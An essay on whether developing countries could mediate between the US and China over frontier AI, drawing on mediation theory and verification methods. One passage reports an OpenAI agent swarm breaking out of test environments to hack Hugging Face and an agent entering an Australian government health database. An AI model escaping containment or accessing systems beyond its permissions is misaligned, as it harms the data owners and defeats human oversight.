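# Developing Countries as Mediators Between the Major Powers on AI

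## The Global South, the AI powers and the demand for states in between

The Global South is a loose political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. These countries hold most of the votes at the United Nations but build almost none of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which come mainly from companies in the United States and China. The governments of those two countries treat AI as a contest with each other. One idea in AI diplomacy is that some developing countries could mediate between the two powers and help them agree on limits. During the Cold War, states outside both blocs tried more than once to do the same for nuclear weapons.

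### The Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement

No treaty defines which countries belong to the Global South. Diplomats often go by membership in the Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' negotiating group at the UN. Seventy-seven governments founded it on 15 June 1964, at the close of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva, and it kept the name as it grew. The group's foreign ministers said in the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that it makes up two thirds of the world's nations and population. The group works out joint positions on trade, finance and development, and it usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". China supports the group but does not consider itself a member. The formula is awkward for mediation because it groups one of the two AI rivals with the countries that might mediate between them.

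The Non-Aligned Movement overlaps with the G77 in membership, but it took up war, peace and disarmament from the start, while the G77 negotiated over economic issues. The leaders of Yugoslavia, Egypt, India, Ghana and Indonesia led the movement's creation in Belgrade in September 1961, drawing on principles that Asian and African governments had agreed at Bandung in 1955. The movement has 120 members, nearly two thirds of the UN. Non-aligned states joined neither Cold War bloc, but they could still have close ties to one of them, as Cuba did with Moscow throughout.

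Some scholars prefer the term "Global Majority", which Okolo and Raji (2026) use in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose people have been cast as ethnic minorities. The term groups countries by shared history, whereas the G77 is defined by membership. Neither shared history nor G77 membership is evidence that the countries want the same things now.

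Developing countries plainly do not all want the same things from AI. India presents itself as a supplier. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that every nation has a right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities, and he promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the rest of the South. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his speech with ten others. The Gulf states are also becoming suppliers, and *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) groups them with China and India as countries that are expanding the technology they offer to others. Malawi's foreign minister, George Chaponda, asked the same General Assembly for debt relief, a fully funded climate loss and damage fund, and permanent African seats with a veto on the Security Council.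 allAfrica's news report of the speech, *Malawi* (2026), does not mention AI. Malawi spends an outsized share of its revenue on servicing debt, and disputes over frontier models are presumably a lower priority.

### Where frontier AI is built

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Training and running them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so computing power, or "compute", has become the usual measure of who can build them. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as reported by The Next Web (2026) in July. The rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf, has about a tenth.

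The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the United States took 72% of the AI compute that came into use from 2022 on, and that its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report from Taipei. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it depends on weaker chips. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering counted computing capacity of every kind, not just AI compute, and put China at 21% and the United States at 46%. He expects China to reach 30% by 2030, according to Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. Because the two estimates measure different things, they can both be right.

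Other measures show a similar pattern. China has three of the roughly sixty largest AI data centres built or under construction in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if China cannot buy foreign memory chips. Ownership of compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI found. American language models drew about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%, according to an analysis by the think tank RAND cited by Third World Network, a developing-country research group.

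The gap between China and the United States is much smaller in AI models than in chips. TIME reported that Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. With a lag that short, neither country could slow progress in the most advanced AI for long by acting alone, and any agreement on limits would need both.

In an arms race, each rival builds up a capability because the other is doing so. Theorists often describe this with a game. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other side does, a side gets one point more by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). So both race, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. To avoid this, each would need some assurance that the other is also holding back. The game leaves out countries outside the contest, though the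 racing may harm them.

AI fits this picture only in part, because companies build most of it to sell. In Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, Guilherme Schneider, a consultant on digital governance, objects to the word "race" because a race has a finish line and one winner, while AI is a general-purpose technology whose effects will arrive unevenly over decades. Schneider also thinks the word encourages secrecy and makes leaders of middle-income countries who want rules first look naive.

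### Five roles for a third state

An intermediary state is any state that acts between rivals. Its role becomes more demanding the more the rivals have to entrust to it.

A host provides the venue, sends the invitations and may chair the meeting. This gives it some say over the guest list and the agenda but little else, and the rival powers concede nothing by attending. Small and medium-sized states already do a good deal of this on AI. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Switzerland will hold an AI summit there in June 2027.

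A messenger carries proposals between governments that do not want to meet or be seen meeting. It must be discreet and accurate, and both sides must believe that it passes on what they gave it.

A drafter writes the compromise text, so neither rival has to make the first concession. A government can accept wording from a third party that it would refuse from its opponent. The drafter has to understand the subject well enough to find language that both could accept. Costa Rica did something similar on a modest scale in Geneva when it suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that different countries can read. The proposal was meant more for the rest of the world than for the two powers.

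A verifier checks whether the parties are keeping an agreement. The rivals must give it something they value, such as access to data centres or training records, and it needs expertise that few governments have. Outsiders can do a little of this work without permission. Epoch AI tracks chips through customs records, which works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of the advanced ones. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. From such records, outsiders can infer where chips may have gone, but not what anyone is training on them.

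An arbiter gives a decision that the rivals have promised in advance to accept. People who call for an "honest arbiter" on AI usually mean a mediator, which helps rivals reach an agreement by hosting, carrying messages and drafting, but cannot impose one. A true arbiter between Washington and Beijing is hard to imagine at present, because the US government opposes global governance of AI and so will not agree to binding rulings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

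### The argument for wanting an intermediary

Why would a developing country want any of this? The case rests on four premises, which governments and scholars tend to voice separately:

1. Developing countries would bear harms from a race that they cannot join.
2. They cannot produce restraint by restraining themselves, so they have to obtain it from others.
3. Siding with one power costs access to the other's technology.
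4. A forum between the two powers gives weight to their numbers.

If all of these premises hold, a country benefits from having a state that both powers will listen to, even if it could never play that role itself. Each premise has some support, and each faces an objection from within the Global South.

### Harms from a race they cannot join

Most developing countries cannot join the AI powers. According to Okolo and Raji's chapter, the cost of training a leading model may reach a billion dollars by 2027, while only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. The figure is 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide. India is a partial exception, and Okolo and Raji count it among the countries building real capacity.

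Only some of the harms come from the rivalry. Accidents could, if competition leads developers to hurry, and countries outside the contest would share the risk. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation recounts both episodes. Australia is a rich American ally, but countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh are exposed too, because a frontier model can get into the records of a country that doesn't build one. The UN panel found in July that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do, according to a United Nations release (2026).

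Coercion is another risk. Schneider describes a Latin American country that runs its power grid, ports or soy exports on a foreign company's AI. In a diplomatic crisis, the supplier or its government could cut off updates or service, which would delay shipments. Schneider also worries about military use, because systems that speed up decisions leave less time to catch a mistake in a crisis.

The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy, which Okolo and Raji summarise, lists risks of a different sort: electronic waste, carbon emissions, data centres that threaten the water supply, job losses, and the erosion of African knowledge and identity. These risks are serious, but most of them would arise even if China and the United States were on good terms, so a treaty between the two would do little about them and a mediator would do even less.

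Governments also disagree about which harm is worst. Many fear missing out on AI more than they fear the technology itself. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned that today's digital divide could become an AI divide. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade, and the International Monetary Fund has estimated a gain of about 4% for sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. Both figures come from Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

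This perhaps undermines the premise less than it seems to. The World Bank's forecast depends on countries first closing their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. If those gaps are what hold Malawi back, it would lose little from slower progress at the frontier, because it is not yet making full use of existing models. A government that expects the next generation of models to be the useful one will see a slowdown as a greater loss.

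### Restraint that only others can supply

A country with no frontier developers, such as Bangladesh, would not slow the frontier by giving up advanced AI. It can ask the two powers to act, bargain with them, or support a procedure through which they might restrain each other. Several governments did ask in September 2026. President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a technology which will affect every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules and linked the issue to the continent's minerals.

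Some developing countries can do more than ask, because they have minerals to bargain with. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including her country's cobalt. But both speakers wanted development, with more processing and more technology at home. In the remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, neither offered minerals in exchange for a slower AI race.

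This is the weakest point in the argument, because the group's formal demands are mostly about access. When Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (2026) at the Geneva dialogue in July, it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and named four areas for work: building capacity, paying for it, turning the dialogue into practical partnerships, and coordinating the UN's own efforts. None of them is a limit on frontier AI. The statement includes a paragraph on safety, followed immediately by a request for help in putting safety principles into practice. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run together, is similar. Its seven priorities include money for infrastructure, mandatory technology transfer and open-source AI. Safety first appears in the seventh, as something developing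 countries should help to define.

Some of these demands work against restraint. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take them back. A government that wants both open models and tight control of dangerous ones therefore has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

Pakistan has come closest to combining the two wishes. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan takes the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, and added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." A slowdown that Washington and Beijing arranged between themselves could easily become gatekeeping, since they might agree to keep the strongest models at home and justify this as a safety measure. Countries that share Dar's worry have a reason to want a third party in the talks, even if the two powers could reach a deal without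 help.

Argentina is at the far end and does not want a mediator to arrange any restraint on AI. President Javier Milei promised not to regulate in advance and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that work with AI agents.

### The price of choosing a side

American companies mostly sell access to models they don't release, while Chinese companies often release theirs for anyone to download. Chatham House describes the choice between them as difficult for countries that neither develop the technology nor fully control it. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that developing countries fear a new "digital colonialism" if they cannot adapt models to their own needs, and that when they look for partners, they increasingly face a choice between the United States and China.

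The choice is serious because it is hard to undo. Schneider gives the case of a government under pressure over crime that signs a credit-backed contract with a Chinese or Western consortium for cameras, facial recognition and predictive policing software. At first the city gets crime maps and quicker response times. After some years, its police organize their work around categories that a foreign vendor set, using software that the vendor treats as a trade secret. When citizens ask about false matches, officials can't explain them, and pressing the vendor for an explanation puts the loans, technical support and next update at risk.

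Governments can raise the cost further. American export controls already limit who can buy the best chips, and an essay in Modern Diplomacy argues that such controls can lock whole regions into one technological sphere. Both powers are also gathering partners, the United States in a group called Pax Silica and China in one called WAICO. The states in between usually hedge, keeping ties with both powers so as not to depend on either. The South Centre similarly warns against being tied to "any single tech ecosystem".

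Hedging is easier while the two powers are talking to each other, so a hedger might value an intermediary. But hedging can also be profitable, which reverses that incentive. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI* (2025) advised Washington that countries of the Global South are "keenly aware of their leverage" and will not accept being treated as pieces in a contest with China. Companies announced more than $250 billion in AI deals in New Delhi, and Microsoft has committed about $50 billion to AI infrastructure across the Global South by the end of the decade, according to Ratna's *India, AI and America’s new 'Global South' strategy*, an opinion piece that welcomes the American push. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the money came because of the rivalry and how much would have come anyway for the sake of India's market. Still, a government courted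 by both powers has less reason to reconcile them than one courted by neither. Private traders can gain too, if the missing servers in the Malaysian trade figures are what they appear to be.

The gains from the rivalry go mainly to countries with a large market, spare electricity or their own capital, such as India and the Gulf monarchies. Malawi has little of any of these. So the states with the best connections to both powers, and the most to offer as go-betweens, may also profit most from the rivalry.

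That is a real difficulty, but a limited one, because commercial competition can be separated from a race towards dangerous capabilities. India could want American and Chinese firms to keep outbidding each other for data centres and also want both governments to agree on tests for systems that might escape control. Similarly, non-aligned governments during the Cold War took aid from both blocs while asking them to stop testing nuclear weapons.

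### What numbers are worth

Two thirds of the nations can pass nearly anything in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote, but they can't in most of the places where AI rules are made. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which there are hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important collaborations. Okolo and Raji similarly complain that the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, are gaining ground although most Global Majority countries had no part in them.

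A universal forum is attractive for that reason. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had no adequate part in making. Interest in AI has grown, and the Center on International Cooperation notes that it came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022.

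But votes in the Assembly do not bind the two powers, as the record of UN resolutions on AI shows. Chatham House says the UN process cannot impose constraints on the United States or China, and expects it to do most good by helping other countries make their rules compatible. Support from many states can still confer legitimacy, which matters to a government that wants the world to buy its technology and adopt its standards. China evidently wants that legitimacy. In July 2026 it delivered a joint statement on AI and accessibility at the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 65 countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN* (2026). Although the subject was uncontroversial, Washington may be wary of a proposed mediator that has endorsed Chinese texts.

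A forum also gives Malawi a vote, which it does not have when a mediating state such as Brazil or India carries a proposal between Washington and Beijing. Malawi then depends on what that state chooses to say on its behalf. Schneider suggests that Brazil could act as a bridge between the North's technology producers and the South's users. That would be useful, but it would not bring the two largest producers closer together. Most of what developing countries asked for in September 2026 also concerned relations between North and South. They wanted a say, money and technology, and hardly anyone asked for a mediator by name.

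The Non-Aligned Movement's history gives reason to doubt that anyone could speak for all developing countries. India fought Pakistan and Iraq fought Iran while all four were members. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, itself a member, in December 1979, the non-aligned states at the UN split 56 to 9, with 26 abstaining, over whether to condemn Moscow. Cuba, which then chaired the movement, was among the nine. On AI, Milei's Argentina and Mottley's Barbados are very far apart. There is some shared ground, as the G77 agreed on a common text in July 2026 and the African Union's 55 members have a common strategy. But it consists largely of requests to richer countries, which are the easiest things for a varied group to agree on.

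The objection is strong against anyone who claims to represent the Global South. It is weaker against a mediator, who has to find terms that the United States and China will both accept and does not need a mandate from 130 governments to do so. Representing and mediating can also conflict. A state that presses both powers for chips, money and open models has its own stake in what they agree, and both will know this when it offers to mediate.

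## What makes a mediator believable

Scholars have argued for half a century about whether a stake in the outcome is a handicap for a mediator. Oran Young wrote in 1967 that a third party is useful only if the rivals see it as having nothing to gain from helping either of them. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, held that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral". Saadia Touval and I. William Zartman disagreed, arguing that mediators usually care about the terms of a settlement as well as about peace, and that rivals accept them because they have power: "leverage is the ticket to mediation". *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) quotes all of them and then uses game theory to test the case for neutrality.

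A mediator with leverage can change what an agreement is worth. If a government expects 40 from a deal and 45 from carrying on without one, a mediator that adds 10 to the deal in aid can secure agreement without persuading anyone. Bias need not prevent this, because a friendly mediator is often best placed to press its friend. Kydd cites research by Christopher Gelpi on crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse when the mediator was their own ally.

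Most developing countries have no leverage over the United States or China, though a government that controls a scarce mineral has a little. Thomas Princen proposed a division of labour that seems to suit them, in which powerful mediators can be biased and use rewards and threats, while weak ones stay neutral and help by providing information. Kydd's model undermines the role Princen gives weak mediators, because it gives the rivals a reason to distrust information from a neutral mediator.

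### Why a pure peacemaker has a reason to lie

In the Falklands crisis Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. This was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. Haig sympathized with Britain, so he would have said the same thing if the British had been bluffing. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Russians told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Russia was on Serbia's side and would not have urged a needless concession. He also mentions a rival account, in which Moscow no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little, so the two cases illustrate his argument more than they prove it.

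In a simple example, two rivals have to split a prize of 100. One, the proposer, makes a single offer, and if the other rejects it, they fight. Each has an even chance of winning the whole prize. War would do 10 worth of damage to the proposer whoever wins, so fighting is worth 40 to it on average. A strong rival would suffer no damage, so fighting is worth 50 to it, while a weak one would suffer 20, which makes fighting worth 30. The proposer doesn't know whether its rival is strong, only that the probability is 0.4.

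Even a strong rival will accept an offer of 50, which leaves the proposer with 50. An offer of 30 leaves the proposer with 70 if the rival is weak, but leads to war, worth 40 to the proposer, if the rival is strong. Its expected value is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58. The proposer therefore offers 30 and accepts a 40% chance of war. It would offer 50 only if it thought the probability that the rival was strong was above two thirds.

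If a mediator has its own evidence about the rival, and that evidence is right nine times in ten, a finding of "strong" raises the probability that the rival is strong to 86%, and a finding of "weak" lowers it to 7%. A proposer that believed the mediator would offer 50 in the first case and 30 in the second, and war would come only when the rival was strong but the evidence wrongly pointed to "weak", which happens 4% of the time.

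Suppose the mediator cares only about peace. If its evidence points to "weak" and it reports this, the proposer offers 30 and there is a 7% chance of war. If it says "strong" instead, the proposer offers 50 and there is no chance of war. The mediator therefore always says "strong". The proposer can work this out, so it learns nothing from the report and goes back to offering 30. The chance of war is again 40%, the same as without a mediator.

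A mediator that also values the proposer's share has reason to tell the truth. Suppose it gains a point for every point of the prize that the proposer ends up with, and loses 30 if there is a war. If its evidence suggests the other side is weak, telling the truth is worth about 67 points to it and lying 50, because the lie gives away part of the prize unnecessarily. Lying is worse when the evidence suggests strength, since it probably starts a war: it is worth about 27, compared with 50 for the truth. The proposer therefore believes the mediator, and the chance of war drops from 40% to 4%, or to zero if the evidence is perfect.

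Whether the mediator is honest depends on how biased it is. With these numbers, it is honest as long as it gains between one ninth of a point and nine points for each point of the proposer's share. Below that range, it cares too little about the share to risk war by saying "weak". Above it, the mediator is "more royalist than the king", in Kydd's phrase, and wants the larger share so much that it says "weak" even when it has evidence to the contrary.

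The result assumes that the mediator is unsure of the rival's strength. A mediator that cared only about peace and knew the rival's strength for certain could be honest, because a weak rival accepts 30 as readily as 50. This is a technical exception, since estimates of another government's resolve always leave room for error. A more important assumption is that the mediator faces no penalty for lying, either now or later. The model also gives the mediator only one job, telling a government whether its opponent will back down. Kydd acknowledges this and lists other work that mediators do, such as making proposals, shaping the agenda and flattering people.

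A biased mediator is also believable only to the side it favours. Washington might believe a friend of the United States who said that China would not slow down without a concession on chips, but Beijing would doubt what the same friend said about American resolve. Kydd allows for a mediator that sides with each rival on a different issue. A state might, for example, agree with Washington on protecting models from theft and with Beijing on open access to them. Such states are probably uncommon because, as Kydd says of mediators in general, a state close enough to one rival to be trusted by it may not know much about the other.

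### Vouching for both sides

Uncertainty about resolve is only one obstacle to a deal. Even if both rivals want one, each may fear that the other will cheat. Reassurance doesn't help in the simple arms-race game, because each side gains by racing whatever the other does. But suppose some governments would rather keep a bargain than cheat on it, so that racing alone is worth 2.5 points to them instead of 4, while joint restraint is still worth 3. Such a government will hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will too. A believable mediator could raise its estimate above that threshold.

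*The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) studies this problem and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about bias. The mediator has some evidence about whether each side keeps its word, and it reports to each side in private. A mediator that wants only cooperation will vouch for both sides, even one that cheats. One that favours Washington could honestly warn Washington about Beijing, but it would also encourage Beijing to trust Washington whether or not Washington deserved it. To be honest with both, the mediator must prefer no cooperation to one side exploiting the other.

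In the published version, Kydd (2006) gives three conditions for such a preference. The mediator must care about the issue, want an outcome somewhere in the middle, and not stand to lose too much from conflict. The last condition is uncomfortable for a peacemaker, because a mediator desperate to avoid a breakdown will again say whatever prevents one.

Both models can be right about bias because they describe different tasks. A mediator needs some bias to tell one side credibly how determined its opponent is. To assure both sides that a bargain is safe, it must dislike cheating by either, so a biased mediator would fail. An agreement to limit frontier AI would involve both tasks, but trust looks like the larger problem, because each power's main reason to race is that the other may be racing.

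On that reading, a country that hedges between the two powers by buying from both American and Chinese suppliers has good reason to fear a world with only one of them. It might well prefer a continued race to a pact that one power secretly broke, which would make its warnings credible. A government that mainly fears an AI catastrophe would be less believable, because it would be tempted to vouch for a doubtful partner to get a pause.

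Both models leave out the penalty for being caught lying, which can partly make up for preferences that would tempt a mediator to lie. In a repeated version of the trust game, rivals hire a mediator only until someone it has vouched for turns out to have cheated. Wanting to be hired again keeps a slightly biased mediator honest, but not a strongly biased one. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that deception hurts democratic mediators more at home, because a free press is more likely to expose it.

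### A mediator that knows only what the parties tell it

The mediators in Kydd's model start with their own evidence. Many real mediators have none, and learn about the dispute by talking to the two sides. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) examines whether such a mediator can help.

In the example with the prize of 100, if the proposer will believe the mediator, a weak rival gains by telling the mediator that it is strong, because it then receives 50 instead of 30. If the proposer will ignore the mediator, the rival can safely admit its weakness, but the admission changes nothing. Every arrangement has one of these two problems. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of bargaining games, a mediator can reach exactly the outcomes that the two sides could reach by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator's preferences are, whether its messages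 are public or private, and however many times they go back and forth.

The theorem's three main conditions are that each side's secret concerns its own costs or resolve, that either side can always walk away, and that the mediator cannot reward or punish. The result need not hold if the mediator brings outside information. Fey and Ramsay's example is Robert Gates, who went to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis with American intelligence and war-game results, and used them to argue that neither would gain from war. Statistical studies generally find that mediators who only pass messages achieve little, though the evidence is mixed.

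This is perhaps the most discouraging result in the literature for a developing country, since passing messages requires fewer resources than any other mediating role. A third state can independently investigate some of what matters in AI, such as how many chips a country has or what a released model can do. But whether China's leaders would accept a slowdown without relief from export controls is a matter of resolve, and a third state will mostly learn what those leaders choose to tell it.

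A mediator may still be useful when two governments refuse to meet. Fey and Ramsay compare mediation with direct talks, so their theorem assumes that direct talks are possible.

### Secrets and the power to walk out

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reach a far more hopeful conclusion in *Mediation and Peace*. Their mediator also has no evidence of its own and no power to enforce anything, yet it prevents as many wars as an arbiter whose rulings are binding. The results differ because each side in Fey and Ramsay's model hides its own cost of fighting, while here each side hides its military strength, which also affects what the other would get from a war.

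Their method is easiest to follow with numbers. War now shrinks a prize of 100 to 70. A strong side takes all 70 from a weak one, and two equally matched sides can expect 35 each. Each side is as likely to be strong as weak. Both tell the mediator in private which they are, and the mediator follows rules that it has announced beforehand:

- If both say they are weak, it recommends an equal split.
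- If both say they are strong, it recommends an equal split half the time. Otherwise it quits, and they fight.
- If one says strong and the other weak, it recommends 70 to 30 in five cases out of eight, and an equal split in the other three.

A strong side that is offered 50 would fight if it knew its rival was weak. But it cannot tell, and fighting is worth exactly 50 on average, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak side has no reason to pretend to be strong, because its gains against a weak rival would be cancelled by its losses when the mediator quit and left it to fight a strong one. War breaks out 12.5% of the time, and an arbiter with full powers could do no better.

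*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) examines how the prospect of talks affects the earlier decision to arm. If talks make war less likely, they also make it less dangerous to enter a dispute heavily armed. The table applies this to the same prize, before either side changes how much it arms.

| Arrangement | Chance of war | What a side gains by being strong |
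|---|---|---|
| No talks | 25% | 12.5 |
| One round of direct talks | 20% | 14 |
| A mediator that keeps secrets | 12.5% | 8.75 |

Direct talks reduce the risk of war in a given dispute, but they raise the reward for arming. In the full model by Meirowitz and colleagues, more states then arm, and the overall risk of war ends up higher than without talks. A mediator reduces both arming and the risk of war, because a weak side can admit its weakness without always being penalized for it. The finding that direct talks do harm assumes that arming is secret and that its cost is neither very low nor very high. The AI counterpart would be a hidden push for stronger models ahead of a negotiation. That seems possible for military systems, but companies build most frontier AI for customers, and a forum in Geneva is unlikely to change their plans much.

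One serious objection to these models is that they require a mediator who wants peace to walk out, and let the rivals fight, when it could still propose a deal. Kydd thinks this is not credible for a real mediator. Hörner and colleagues reply that mediators recognise the value of being able to quit, but concede that without a commitment to do so, mediation may be no better than direct talks. A government that had staked its prestige on bringing Washington and Beijing together would find it especially hard to leave.

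The other objection comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of people bargain over a resource, either directly or through a computer that followed the theoretically best rules. People were more honest with the computer, especially about being weak, but they did not reach peace more often. The scheme works only if strong players can rely on what others report, and even a few false reports give them a reason to reject an equal split. Small mistakes barely reduced the players' payoffs, so they kept making them. The mediator's advantage depends on players' uncertainty about their opponents, which was also the most fragile part of the scheme. Diplomats have more experience and more at stake than laboratory subjects, but they follow no published formula, so the experiment is a fair reason to doubt that a real mediator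 could match an arbiter.

### Six conditions for AI

A mediator between the United States and China on AI would have to overcome each of these problems. The theories suggest six conditions:

1. Independent information: it can learn something relevant that the two governments did not tell it.
2. Technical skill: it can evaluate models and judge whether evidence about chips or training is genuine.
3. Access: officials and developers on both sides will talk to it and show it things.
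4. Secure handling of secrets: what one side reveals does not leak to the other or to anyone else.
5. A cost for lying: it would lose something it values if either side caught it in a false report.
6. Ability to withstand a cut-off: it can deliver an unwelcome finding even if a supplier threatens to withhold chips or models.

The first condition follows from Fey and Ramsay. The second makes the first usable, because a government that cannot test a model has to take the developer's word for what it does. Access also addresses Kydd's worry that a state close to one rival knows little about the other. Hörner's mediator gets its advantage from secrecy, which is harder to provide in AI than in most diplomacy because the secrets may include a frontier model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. An intermediary holding such material would attract intelligence services from around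 the world.

The condition that small states can most easily meet is having something to lose by lying. A country whose trade and diplomacy depend on everyone's trust has a lot to lose if it is caught lying even once. It helps if the country mediates regularly, since a reputation matters little to a state that expects to mediate only once.

The last condition does not appear in the formal models, where nobody can punish the mediator, but it follows from them. A supplier's threat gives the mediator a new interest in that supplier's share of the outcome. A large enough threat pushes the mediator's bias past the useful limit, and the other side will stop listening. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that the strategies of "middle powers", advanced economies such as Japan, India and Canada, all depend on computing power, model weights and access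 to advanced systems, none of which these countries control. This dependence matters less if the two major powers compete mainly to sell, because a middle power can then buy from both. If both share their best models only with trusted partners, it has to choose a patron, which would end its usefulness as a mediator.

The conditions also conflict with each other. The surest way to gain technical skill is to build and run large models, which takes chips that now come mostly from American companies. The countries most able to evaluate frontier AI may therefore be among the most vulnerable to losing their supply. A country with little AI industry is freer to speak, but it may have nothing to add to what a developer has already said about its model. Evaluating a model takes less computing power than training one, so a modest national laboratory with good staff might partly avoid this conflict.

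A state doesn't have to meet all six conditions for every job. A host needs little besides access, while a drafter also needs technical skill. Verification is the most demanding job, and it is also where the comparison with nuclear weapons is least encouraging.

### Detecting a test and checking a training run

An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders, and other countries can record them without anyone's permission. Analysts can usually distinguish these waves from those of an earthquake, although a very small explosion is harder to identify. Nuclear testing is therefore close to an ideal subject for an independent mediator, because a third state with seismometers and trained staff can learn something about a test without relying on the tester.

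AI models are trained inside data centres, where outsiders can see external features such as the building's size, power lines and cooling. They can also follow chips through trade records. But the same chips that train a model also run it for customers, and satellite images don't show which they are doing. Even if outsiders could detect training, they would still need to know whether the model was permitted. A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit on chips or electricity would become looser each year unless the parties kept revising it.

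A check on training would therefore have to take place largely inside the developer's facilities, with its consent. The developer might declare its chips for inspectors to count, and keep a log of each large training run with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick stretches of the log at random, repeat the calculation on hardware they trust, and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. They would also check whether the declared work accounts for the hours the declared chips were in use.

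Random checks can be quite effective. If 5% of the stretches in a log are false, inspectors who rerun 60 of them at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would have to allow for tiny numerical differences, because the same calculation rarely gives identical results on different machines. A larger weakness is that the log covers only what the developer declared, so inspectors would still need chip records and outside intelligence to find a hidden data centre. Each step also exposes data, methods or weights that the developer has spent heavily to protect.

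Confirming that a training run took place as declared also does not show what the resulting model can do. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that large models are opaque by nature, and that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it gives a particular answer. In Tran's view, this shifts power from those who understand a model to those who audit and certify it, much as drug regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Washington and Beijing cannot credibly check each other, so technically capable states in between could do the checking for them. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India.

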